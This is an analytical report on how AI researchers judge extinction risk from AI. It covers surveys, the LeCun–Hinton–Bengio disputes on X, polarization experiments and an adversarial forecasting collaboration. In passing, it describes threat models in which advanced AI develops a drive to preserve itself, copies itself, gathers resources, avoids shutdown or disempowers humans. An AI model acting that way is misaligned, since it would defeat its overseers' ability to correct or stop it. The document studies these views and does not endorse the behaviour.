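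They also worried more about other risks. Portfolio reports that 83% found it substantially or extremely concerning that AI could help spread false information, such as deepfakes, over the next 30 years. 77% said the same of large-scale manipulation of public opinion, and 46% of a powerful AI with badly set goals. In a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in answer to an open-ended question. Mitchell, who had argued in Toronto that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms, could cite that 3% in support. But it doesn't contradict the 51%, because people can take a risk seriously without naming it as their main concern.

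Estimates of AI risk depend almost as much on how a survey defines disaster as on whom it asks. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes three rounds of questions to 272 AI experts in late 2025. The experts judged 18 of 24 risks more than 10% likely to have catastrophic results by 2030 if companies and governments carried on as usual. The examples of a catastrophe included a financial loss of more than $100 billion, which a single hurricane has caused, so these results are less alarming than they first appear next to AI Impacts' figures.

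Small polls by the press in late 2026 found researchers still divided. The technology site Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers between 1 and 9 October. According to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*, more than four in ten gave at least a 10% chance to an AI-caused catastrophe this century, and nearly half expected AI to be good for humanity overall. Nearly 40% wanted to slow the most powerful models, and another 15.7% wanted a temporary halt. Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (2026), apparently about the same poll, took the result as a sign that unease had spread beyond a small group of safety campaigners. AI Impacts' figures show that it had already spread that far at least four years earlier. Support for a slowdown may be newer, but with 103 people the sampling error alone is about ten points either way, and Cybernews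 and AI Impacts asked different questions.

The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk of extinction or a comparable loss of control before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that three mathematics professors at Chalmers in Gothenburg put the risk at 60 to 80%, while some respondents thought the evidence for it very weak. Others said that nobody knows enough to give a number, an answer that surveys requiring a percentage tend to miss.

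### Why researchers disagree

Severin Field, who ran his survey during a summer fellowship on AI safety in Cambridge, wanted to know what explained the numbers. He thought the online argument was turning tribal, with people calling each other "doomer" and "accelerationist". He emailed 1,090 people, mostly researchers who had published at the NeurIPS conference, along with about 100 doctoral students, roughly 20 of his LinkedIn contacts and the safety researchers on the fellowship. About 10% replied, giving him 111 respondents.

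Field based his questions on transcripts of 42 interviews in which another researcher, Vael Gates, had presented AI experts with the standard arguments for existential risk. He had a language model pull out the main objections and turned the most common into nine statements for people to agree or disagree with. The answers formed two clusters. People in the first saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own, that humans could always turn them off, and that talk of catastrophe was overstated. People in the second saw AI as an uncontrollable agent and expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves. The first view is close to LeCun's, except that he wants to build machines that do have goals, and the second is close to Hinton's.

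These clusters are tendencies, and many people fell between them. Field reports in his abstract that 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks (77% in his tables). But 43% agreed that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated. Since the two figures add up to at least 120%, at least a fifth of the respondents must have agreed with both statements. The two views are compatible. An engineer can think that the public exaggerates the danger of nuclear power and still want reactor designers to worry about meltdowns. Bengio could have cited the first figure, and LeCun the second, as proof that the field agreed with him.

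Field's most quoted finding is how little many of his respondents knew about AI safety concepts. Sixty-three percent had never heard of instrumental convergence or had heard only the name, and 21% said they knew it fairly well or well. Russell and LeCun had argued over this idea in 2019, and Hinton brought it up in Las Vegas. The respondents who knew least about it were more likely to call the risks overstated. Of those who knew about scalable oversight (ways to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% thought people could always just turn an AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

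Field suggests that some scepticism comes more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with it. The correlation between familiarity and worry fits the opposite explanation just as well, because people who are already afraid of AI will read about the danger and learn the vocabulary, while people who think the fear is silly have no reason to. Believers in astrology likewise know more of its terms than non-believers, which doesn't mean that non-believers should study it more. Field's most worried respondents were also slightly less familiar with ordinary machine-learning concepts, so a sceptic could argue that they worry because they don't know enough about how the systems work.

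The link is also weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and calling the risks overstated was −0.23, so one accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other. Safety researchers probably strengthen the correlation, since they know the terms and worry about the risks. Every average that Field gives for this group is a whole number of sevenths, which suggests that it had only seven people. Even if ignorance explains the average sceptic's view, it can't explain LeCun's, because he had debated instrumental convergence with Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook.

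Field ran a small test of his explanation. He gave each respondent one of four short passages to read and asked for their views before and after. One was by Russell, one was an older warning about technology by the computer scientist Bill Joy, and one was a vivid account of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. The fourth, included for comparison, was a magazine article that didn't mention extinction. Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance. If ignorance were the whole problem, Russell's passage should have moved people more. But only 87 respondents got this far, or about 22 per passage, and a few minutes of reading is a poor substitute for knowing a subject. The result is also consistent with a real but modest effect.

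### Likes on LeCun's posts

Researchers could also respond to the exchanges on X itself. A public dataset of LeCun's posts from the autumn of 2023 includes the number of likes on most of them, with counts above a thousand rounded.

| LeCun's post | Likes |
|---|---|
| The photograph with Hinton and Bengio | 9,000 |
| Open models "will soon become unbeatable" | 3,400 |
| The appeal to the "silent majority" | 2,100 |
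| A defence of jazz against somebody who called it failed music | 1,400 |
| Nuclear weapons and AI "could not be more different" | 1,300 |
| The "vast majority" of AI scientists | 684 |
| One Big Tech company is "not lying about AI existential risk" | 308 |
| A reply to Tegmark on why AI won't kill everyone | 194 |

The likes in the table are a rough guide to attention, and they are encouraging. The friendly photograph got more than four times as many as the call to arms, and about 29 times as many as the joke about lying companies. LeCun's followers apparently enjoyed seeing the three laureates get along, and were much less interested in his reply to Tegmark, which addressed the question in dispute.

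These like counts don't measure what researchers thought. Anyone with an account can like a post, and the dataset doesn't include who did. X has no button for disagreement, so a post that half its readers hate can get as many likes as one that few people mind. People also like posts for different reasons. Someone who fully agreed with Hinton could like the photograph, and someone could like the "silent majority" post for its support of open models without having an opinion on extinction. The number of likes also depends on how many people saw the post, which X's ranking software largely determines. A reply to Tegmark usually reaches fewer people than a standalone post.

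Even if all 2,100 people who liked the appeal to the "silent majority" were published AI researchers who agreed with every word, they would amount to only about a tenth of the number AI Impacts wrote to in 2024. Nearly the same number of people answered that survey, and half of them put the risk at 10% or more.

### Researchers who joined in, and those who didn't

One of LeCun's supporters, posting as alex_peys, wrote that many researchers were "too busy working on this stuff" to argue on Twitter, but that LeCun was "completely right here", as he had been about neural networks and "the cake thing". He was referring to LeCun's old comparison of intelligence to a cake, in which learning without labels is the sponge and other kinds of learning are only the icing and the cherry. LeCun thanked him for his reply.

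This is good evidence that some working researchers agreed with LeCun and stayed out of the argument because they had better things to do. It can't show how many, because people on the other side may have been just as busy. One reason alex_peys gave for trusting LeCun was that he had been right about neural networks, but so had Hinton and Bengio, who disagreed with LeCun about extinction risk.

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, didn't want to join either camp. He wrote that his position was "not exactly identical" to anything the key players had said in public, then listed the points on which he agreed with them. LeCun replied that he agreed with all of Kambhampati's points. Agreement like this got little attention compared with the exchanges about nuclear weapons and Skynet.

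Field's respondents were blunter when he asked them to describe, in their own words, the top misconception about catastrophic risk from AI. One named the belief that AI would eventually destroy humans, and another named the belief that catastrophe is impossible. A third complained that people assume the warnings are only about LLMs. Byrnes had noticed a similar confusion in the Toronto debate.

By 2026 some of the busy researchers were speaking up, though not in the way LeCun had hoped. After Coxon resigned from Anthropic that September, Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment there, backed him on X. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" he wrote in a post quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). He put the chance above 10% within the next decade.

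Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, then published video interviews with 12 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared humanity's chances to a coin toss. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the risk of extinction at 10% or more, which he called absurdly high. He said he would leave if he didn't believe his work directly reduced the danger. Mary Phuong, also of Google DeepMind, told viewers to be suspicious of her because a laboratory paid her salary.

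Palisade admits that its sample isn't representative. It approached people through its own contacts, most of those who agreed had something they wanted to say, and too many came from safety teams. On their own, the interviews are therefore about as informative as alex_peys's post, but they partly fill a gap in the surveys. AI Impacts thinks its 2024 sample included too few people from the leading companies, which publish less and less at the conferences where it finds its respondents. The interviews show that some people inside those companies who know the systems well are seriously afraid, but nobody has polled the companies' whole research staff in the same way.

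### What changed researchers' minds

The AI Impacts surveys suggest that new systems changed researchers' minds about timing faster than anything changed their minds about risk. Respondents gave machines a 50% chance of being able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2061 when asked in 2016, by 2059 when asked in 2022, by 2047 in October 2023, and by 2042 at the end of 2024. The biggest change came between the summer before ChatGPT's release and the autumn after it. Over the same period, the only comparable result on extinction and disempowerment barely changed, with a majority putting the chance at 5% or more both times.

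If the exchanges of spring and summer 2023 had persuaded many researchers that AI might kill everyone, or that it couldn't, the risk answers would probably have changed by October. But the measure is crude, and would miss people who moved from 10% to 40%, or equal numbers converted in opposite directions. The forecast dates aren't entirely reliable either. When AI Impacts asked in the 2024 round about automating every occupation instead of every task, the answer was 2098, 56 years later than for tasks, and the researchers running the survey could not fully explain the gap.

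Gates's interviews with about 100 AI experts in early 2022 give some idea of what researchers find persuasive. Gates concluded that machine-learning researchers prefer technical material, written by other machine-learning researchers, with less philosophy in it. By that standard, the dispute on X had ideal participants but a very poor format. Such an audience would want to read two Turing laureates arguing about whether LLMs can plan, but Hinton's one-line comment about open-sourcing nuclear weapons has no technical content.

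No published study appears to have measured how these exchanges affected researchers' opinions. That would require questioning the same researchers before and after, and finding out which posts they had read. AI Impacts draws a new sample for each round of its survey. Surveying the same people again is hard to do well. *Forecasting AI Progress* reports a 2019 follow-up with some of the people who had answered a 2016 survey. Their forecast for human-level AI had moved from 2062 to 2076, but the group was so small that the change could have been chance.

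*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* comes closer in design because it compares answers collected at a single public event at Harvard. But the audience had chosen to come, and its average estimate of the risk before anyone spoke was 50.5%, about three times the average among AI researchers in 2023. Like the Munk vote, it covers a lay audience. If enough of the same researchers answered the AI Impacts surveys in both 2022 and 2023, comparing their answers would be more useful, although it still couldn't separate the effect of the posts from that of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

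## Whether short, hostile exchanges hardened positions

The evidence on whether the posts hardened anyone's views is indirect. It consists of what the six main participants said over the years and experiments on other social media users, most of them American voters. The participants and their readers need to be considered separately because the posts could have affected them differently. For example, LeCun and Hinton could have become more fixed in their views while their readers lost interest, or stayed friends while their readers split into hostile camps.

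### What would count as entrenchment

Entrenchment means that an exchange makes a position firmer or less open to concession, not just that someone keeps the same view. LeCun already thought in 2016 that an AI takeover was extremely unlikely, so if he still thought so in 2026, he didn't get that view from the quarrels of 2023.

The signs that a quarrel hardened a participant's position would be that his estimate of extinction risk moved further from his opponents' afterward, that he took back a concession, or that he became unwilling to say what would change his mind. AI was also changing, which could have shifted his views too. Something other than the quarrel probably caused the shift if it began before the quarrel, or if researchers who took no part in it shifted just as much.

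Readers are harder to study, because most leave no record of their views and the ones who post are the most engaged. Researchers would need to ask people what they think, show the exchanges to some of them and something else to the rest, and then ask everyone again. Nobody appears to have done this with posts about AI risk.

### What the participants said over time

| | Before 2023 | In 2023 | Latest |
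|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun | 2016: a takeover is extremely unlikely and would take many stupid mistakes | Puts the risk below 1% | Autumn 2026: not worried "at all" |
| Ng | 2015: worrying about evil AI is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars | October: extinction is a bad idea that big companies are spreading | 2024: safety depends on the application, not the technology |
| Hinton | 2015: clever things are hard to control, but AI won't match the brain before 2070 | Spring: extinction is "not inconceivable". October: AI is an "existential threat" | September 2026: a 10% risk within a decade is not unreasonable |
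| Bengio | 2017: people should set aside their fears | May: signs the extinction statement. November: nobody knows enough to dismiss the risk | Autumn 2026: companies should stop developing more capable systems |
| Tegmark | 2014: co-founds an institute that campaigns on catastrophic risks | March: calls for a six-month pause. June: puts the risk above 10% | October 2025: his institute wants a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe |
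| Yudkowsky | 2022: humanity is not going to solve alignment | March: calls for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs | September 2025: if anyone builds it, everyone dies |

LeCun, Ng, Tegmark and Yudkowsky had all taken sides before ChatGPT came out. Yudkowsky's 2022 line comes from an April Fools' Day post, but his later writing suggests he meant it. Tegmark's demands grew from a short pause to an open-ended ban, though he had been campaigning about the same danger for years.

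Hinton and Bengio changed their views a great deal, but they did so before their public quarrels with LeCun in October 2023, and both gave the progress of AI as a reason. Bengio had also sat through the long argument between LeCun and Russell in 2019, which was better than anything on Twitter in 2023, but by his own account he still gave too little attention to loss of control afterwards.

Hinton's statements got stronger after the quarrels, going from calling extinction "not inconceivable" to giving it a 10% to 20% chance within 30 years by December 2024. The quarrels may have entrenched him, but watching AI improve for another year and a half could have had the same effect. The AI Impacts surveys provide a rough control group, since most of the researchers who answered them had presumably never argued with LeCun. Their mean estimates for extinction or disempowerment, 16.2% in October 2023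 and 18.3% in December 2024, both fall within Hinton's range. His estimate was somewhat more alarming because it had a time limit and covered only extinction, but if the quarrels had driven him to an extreme, it should have been much further from theirs.

A man who is digging in should also stop making concessions. The participants made these:

- In 2019 LeCun accepted that nobody can predict every effect of a fixed objective, so people must be able to change it.
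- In April 2023 Yudkowsky admitted that Facebook's effect on teenagers could not excuse his own conduct.
- In June 2023 LeCun called autoregressive LLMs "intrinsically unsafe" and admitted that his own design was untested.
- The same month, after talking to Hinton and Bengio, Ng agreed with Hinton that researchers needed a rough consensus on the risks, and with Bengio that they should describe concrete scenarios.
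- In October 2023 LeCun allowed that Hassabis was sincere and that Hinton and Bengio were helping lobbyists only "inadvertently".
- In November 2023 Bengio called concentration of power the second most serious problem after extinction. It was the danger that worried LeCun most.
- In August 2025 Hinton accepted that people could not keep clever machines submissive, and proposed building motives into them, as LeCun had for years.
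- In October 2026 LeCun said that AI still mostly reproduced what people already knew, but made an exception for mathematics and programming.

Three of these concessions came after the worst exchanges on X, so the quarrels didn't stop the participants from making them. LeCun wrote "inadvertently" during a sharp exchange, in a reply to Hinton's post about leaving Google. However, none of the six seems to have cited an opponent's post as his reason for revising his estimate of how likely extinction is.

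The best evidence that positions hardened is how LeCun described other people. In 2023 he granted that some technology leaders were genuinely worried. By June 2025 he was calling Amodei dishonest, corrupt or full of himself, and by late 2026 he claimed that Amodei had been exaggerating the dangers for years to stay in control. But the evidence is mixed. In October 2023 LeCun had already accused Amodei of seeking regulatory capture, and he also called Amodei "deluded", which implies that Amodei believes what he says.

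Hinton's attack on Ng can't explain why Ng's position seemed to harden in 2023. Ng was listening politely to the worried researchers in June, and by October he was calling their central claim a bad idea in an interview. Hinton attacked him for that interview only after he gave it. Ng was objecting to licences for AI developers, which governments were by then discussing seriously.

LeCun's unchanged position may be more telling than anything he said. LLMs became far better at long tasks than he had expected. Since he had relied on their weakness, this might have made him a little more worried, but it didn't. He can answer that developers have added so much to these systems that they are no longer the LLMs he was talking about. Perhaps defending his view in public for years, including on Twitter, made it harder to give up. But he also runs a company that will do better if LLMs reach their limits,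 and outsiders can't separate the two influences.

### Two predictions about LeCun

In April 2023, two readers of LeCun's exchange with Yudkowsky disagreed about whether LeCun would change his mind if he took the argument more seriously. The more hopeful reader guessed that LeCun was hardly trying. This reader thought that people who accuse an opponent of scaring teenagers usually feel that almost any argument will do, often because they believe they outrank the opponent. If a ban on training models larger than GPT-4 gained political support, the reader argued, LeCun would have to make an effort, which would make him more likely to see the danger. The other reader cited research on motivated reasoning, in which people use their intelligence to defend what they already want to believe, and replied that LeCun would probably just "find more clever ways to not believe" the arguments.

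No government came close to banning models larger than GPT-4, but the EU regulated the largest models, and California did the same in 2025, a year after its governor vetoed SB 1047. By 2026 even the heads of AI laboratories wanted to slow down. LeCun debated in Toronto, talked to Fridman at length, and explained step by step how his own design would stay under control, but he did not change his mind.

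The pessimistic reader was therefore right about the outcome, but less clearly so about the clever new defences. In 2026 LeCun still relied mainly on the arguments he gave Russell in 2019, that engineers will fix problems as they appear and that a well-designed machine will obey its objectives. His account of guardrails became more detailed, but he had proposed the design before the exchange with Yudkowsky. He offered nothing new when he spoke to Fortune and in Seoul.

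The pessimistic prediction is also flawed, because someone who has already decided that the danger is real cannot tell a good reason to doubt it from a clever excuse for ignoring it. Under that prediction, even a brilliant new argument from LeCun would have counted as an excuse. Both readers assumed that he was wrong, and neither considered that he might think harder about the question and reach the same answer for good reasons.

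### What happens to people who read hostile posts

The experimental evidence on audiences comes from party politics. *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization* (Bail, Argyle and colleagues, 2018) reports the experiment closest to the situation of a LeCun supporter who keeps seeing posts by Yudkowsky. The researchers surveyed 1,652 Democrats and Republicans who used Twitter at least three times a week. A week later they offered a randomly chosen group $11 to follow an automated account for a month, without saying what it would post. The account reposted 24 messages a day from politicians, commentators and organisations on the other side. Participants rated their agreement with ten policy statements on a seven-point scale before and after the month.

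Republicans who received the offer became more conservative by 0.12 points on average. For the 53 who could answer every question about what the account had posted, the estimated effect was 0.60 points. This estimate is probably too high, because it assumes that the account had no effect on people who read it less carefully and so attributes the whole change to those 53. Democrats became more liberal by 0.02 points, which is indistinguishable from no change.

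So a month of reading opposing views may have hardened Republicans' positions slightly and left Democrats' unchanged. Bail and colleagues could not identify the cause. They note that Republicans may have reacted to seeing more politics of any kind, or to the prominent people the account reposted, who are more polarised than ordinary voters. They also paid people to read messages that most would have scrolled past. Earlier survey experiments had suggested that correcting a false belief can strengthen it, but two later studies failed to reproduce that result.

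Other field experiments have had conflicting results. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) cites one in which showing people more from the other side reduced polarisation and one in which it increased polarisation. Large experiments on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election found that neither switching users to a chronological feed nor changing how much they saw from their own side affected their political attitudes.

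Piccardi and colleagues suspected that these experiments had changed the wrong thing, and that a post's hostility matters rather than who wrote it. In the summer of 2024 they recruited Americans who used X and had them install a browser extension that could rearrange their feeds. An LLM checked each political post for eight attitudes, including hatred of the other party and support for political violence, and the extension treated a post as hostile if it expressed at least four. For some participants it moved these posts far down the feed, and for others it added more of them, taken from other participants' feeds. Control groups kept their normal feeds. In total, 1,256 people completed the study.

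In an experiment that Piccardi and colleagues published in *Science* in 2025, people who had seen fewer hostile posts for a week rated the other party 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group did, on a scale from 0 to 100. People who had seen more rated it 2.5 degrees colder. The 95% confidence intervals run from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees and from 0.17 to 4.79, so either effect could be close to zero. The researchers equate the effect with about three years of change in how Americans feel about the other party. That comparison makes it sound bigger than it is, since the national average moves by less than a degree a year.

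Most participants didn't notice that anything had changed, so they probably weren't giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. Hostile posts also made people angrier and sadder, by about four to five points out of 100 on questions placed inside the feed. A survey at the end of the study found no such difference, so the mood probably passed quickly.

The thermometer measures feelings about people, not opinions about policy. If the result carries over to AI, a week of reading about "apocalyptic cults" and corporate lobbyists would make followers like the other camp a little less, but might not change their estimate of extinction risk. LeCun's record looks similar, since his opinion of Amodei got worse while his opinion of the risk stayed much the same.

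### Rewards for outrage, and room to explain

Readers also affect what people write. Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021), in *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, analysed 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 Twitter users and ran two behavioural experiments with 240 people. They found that likes and shares act as a reward, so people whose outrage earns approval express more of it later. According to the British Psychological Society's *"Liking" outraged posts encourages people to express more outrage in the future* (2021), users in politically moderate networks were most sensitive to this reward.

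Learning to sound angrier doesn't necessarily make someone believe anything more firmly, so it is a possible route to entrenchment, not a case of it. The explanation also fits LeCun badly. His friendly photograph with Hinton and Bengio got far more likes than his joke about companies lying, so if likes influenced what he posted, they would have encouraged more photographs like that one. Piccardi and colleagues likewise found that hostile political posts drew no more engagement than milder political ones.

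*Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks* (Brady, Wills and colleagues, 2017) reported that posts with moral and emotional language spread further. *Reconsidering Evidence of Moral Contagion in Online Social Networks* (Burton, Cruz and Hahn) objected that the usual correlations and significance tests are poorly suited to such noisy data. A preregistered replication that Brady led in 2025 found the effect again, with sharing about 13% higher and a plausible range of 6% to 20%. Hinton's line about open-sourcing nuclear weapons is the sort of post that might spread further for this reason. But the replication measured only how far posts spread, not whether rewards make people angrier or whether readers change their minds.

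All of this evidence is about hostility. The best evidence about brevity comes from November 2017, when Twitter doubled the limit on tweets from 140 to 280 characters. Jaidka, Zhou and Lelkes (2019) treated this as a natural experiment in *Brevity is the Soul of Twitter*. They collected almost 400,000 replies to members of Congress from the 100 days before the change and the 100 days after (Good Authority, *Twitter got somewhat more civil when tweets doubled in length*). They trained software to recognise abuse, reasons given for an opinion, and attempts to check facts or solve a problem.

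With more room to write, people were more polite and gave more reasons, but they showed less empathy and less respect for other people's views. The effects were small, with a difference of just over 1% in the average quality of discussion. There was little abuse to remove, since only about 4% of the messages were uncivil, according to Philadelphia Magazine's *Penn Study Finds People Who Send Longer Tweets Are Less Mean*. In the Annenberg School for Communication's *Brevity is the Soul of Twitter*, Lelkes warned against using the result to compare platforms, which differ in much more than message length.

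By the time LeCun and Yudkowsky were arguing, paying subscribers could explain themselves in posts of thousands of characters, so the character limit explains less about the tone of 2023 than it might have in 2016. The study doesn't show whether longer posts would have changed anyone's mind, because it measured how people wrote and not what they believed.

### From party voters to Turing laureates

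People who followed the AI dispute without technical training are probably fairly similar to the people in these experiments. AI researchers are less similar, and those who took part in the dispute are the least similar.

Hostile posts would probably harden AI researchers' positions less than they harden voters'. Party loyalty often begins in childhood and is tied to friends, neighbours and a way of life. The camps in the AI dispute were years old by 2023, but hardly anyone had grown up in one, and Hinton and Bengio had only just changed their minds. They and LeCun had also been friends for decades, and scientists are under some professional pressure to follow evidence. In the interview with Philadelphia Magazine, one of the researchers who studied tweet length called academic Twitter "very healthy" and supportive, though this was a personal impression.

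Other differences point the opposite way. An expert who wants to keep a belief is better equipped to find arguments for it, as the pessimistic reader expected LeCun to do. More importantly, the voters in the experiments read other people's posts and answered surveys in private, while LeCun and Hinton wrote under their own names and were mocked by opponents in front of their colleagues. Admitting a mistake under those conditions is much harder than moving a slider in a survey, and none of these experiments measured how a public attack affects the person attacked.

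The effects were also small. The average change among Republicans who received the offer was 0.12 points, or 2% of the seven-point scale's range, and the changes on the feeling thermometer were also about 2% of its range. If effects of that size carried over to AI researchers, they would be too small to explain why LeCun and Hinton disagreed so strongly, though years of exposure might have a larger effect than a week or a month.

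### Eight weeks of careful argument

Blaming short, hostile exchanges for hardening positions implies that a better format would have brought people closer together. The Forecasting Research Institute tried one in April and May 2023, while LeCun was arguing with Yudkowsky and Tegmark on Twitter. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues ran an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why, and a moderator holds them to a fair account of each other's views. They describe the result in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, which the institute published in 2024.

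Eleven sceptics and 11 worried participants took part in the project. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting world events, and the other two were domain experts. The worried participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well. Over eight weeks the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. Participants wrote out their reasons on a private forum. Every two weeks, each had a video call with someone from the other group, and both had to summarise the other's position. Moderators stepped in when a discussion became combative.

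| Median estimate of an AI catastrophe by 2100 | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Worried participants | 25% | 20% |

Catastrophe here meant extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover for at least a million years, so a world in which many people lived under the control of machines would not necessarily count. The gap between the medians shrank from about 25 percentage points to about 20, but argument accounted for only part of the change. Six worried participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take the danger seriously after GPT-4 came out. One had reconsidered how often other species died out after humans appeared. Another had shifted some probability from catastrophe to an AI takeover, which put some of the danger outside the definition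 but did not remove it. The sixth gave no reason.

At the end, Rosenberg and colleagues asked everyone for the best arguments on each side, and the two groups' lists largely matched, so misunderstanding does not explain the gap that remained. One sceptic wrote part of the worried side's case as a member of that side would, complaining of the sceptics' "smug dismissiveness".

The groups also agreed that AI had around a 90% chance of outperforming people in nearly all economically important work by 2100. They differed over how soon AI would far surpass people in everything, how often it would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. Much of the dispute was about timing. The median worried participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. The two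 groups gave similar chances, 40% and 30%, that the next thousand years would bring at least one of a set of terrible outcomes that included extinction, the loss of half the population and widespread misery.

Rosenberg and colleagues also looked for questions about events before 2030 whose answers would bring the groups closer together. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that an AI could copy itself, gather resources and avoid shutdown. Learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical worried participant from 22.7 points to about 21.5.

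The sceptics and the worried group still judged evidence differently. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many untested steps. The worried group reasoned from what happened to other large animals when a more intelligent species arrived. LeCun and Hinton differ in much the same way. LeCun wanted to see a design before he worried, while Hinton reasoned from how rarely less intelligent things control more intelligent ones.

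This weakens the case against the short format. Twenty-two people who were paid to listen to each other for eight weeks barely converged, so there is little reason to think that LeCun and Hinton would have agreed if they had written at greater length. Low estimates also tend to stay low even when the people who hold them aren't stubborn. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% cannot consistently think there is more than a 10% chance of later raising it to 1%, because a 10% chance of reaching 1% already accounts for the whole 0.1%. A consistent sceptic should therefore expect to keep a low estimate, as LeCun did.

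The collaboration shows that courtesy and time don't guarantee agreement, but it leaves open whether rudeness drives people further apart. Rosenberg and colleagues chose participants who disagreed strongly, and had no comparison group that argued in insults. The long format also left participants able to state the other side's case, which the exchanges on Twitter did not. In the same weeks, LeCun was telling Aaronson that neither Hinton nor Bengio gave extinction a significant probability.

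Disagreement persists in other long formats too. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, analyses what people said about AI risk on Fridman's podcast, where conversations can last for hours. It describes lasting divisions among people who all want AI to benefit humanity, and traces these divisions to different premises about definitions, facts, causes and morals.

People who are new to the subject change their minds more easily. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* compares the answers of 89 people before and after a talk and discussion at Harvard in March 2026 with Soares, who is one of the study's two authors. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the danger beforehand, nine raised their estimates of the risk and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. The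 numbers are small, the audience had just heard a case for alarm, and there was no comparison group. Still, the pattern suggests that if the exchanges on X changed any estimates, they were more likely those of newcomers than of researchers who had followed the subject for years.

For both groups in the collaboration, one of the most informative questions about the future was whether their own peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is most likely because people assume a trusted colleague who changes his mind must have learned something. Hinton's change of mind in 2023 may therefore have influenced other researchers more than any of his replies to LeCun, although the AI Impacts surveys show no clear jump in researchers' estimates of the risk that year.
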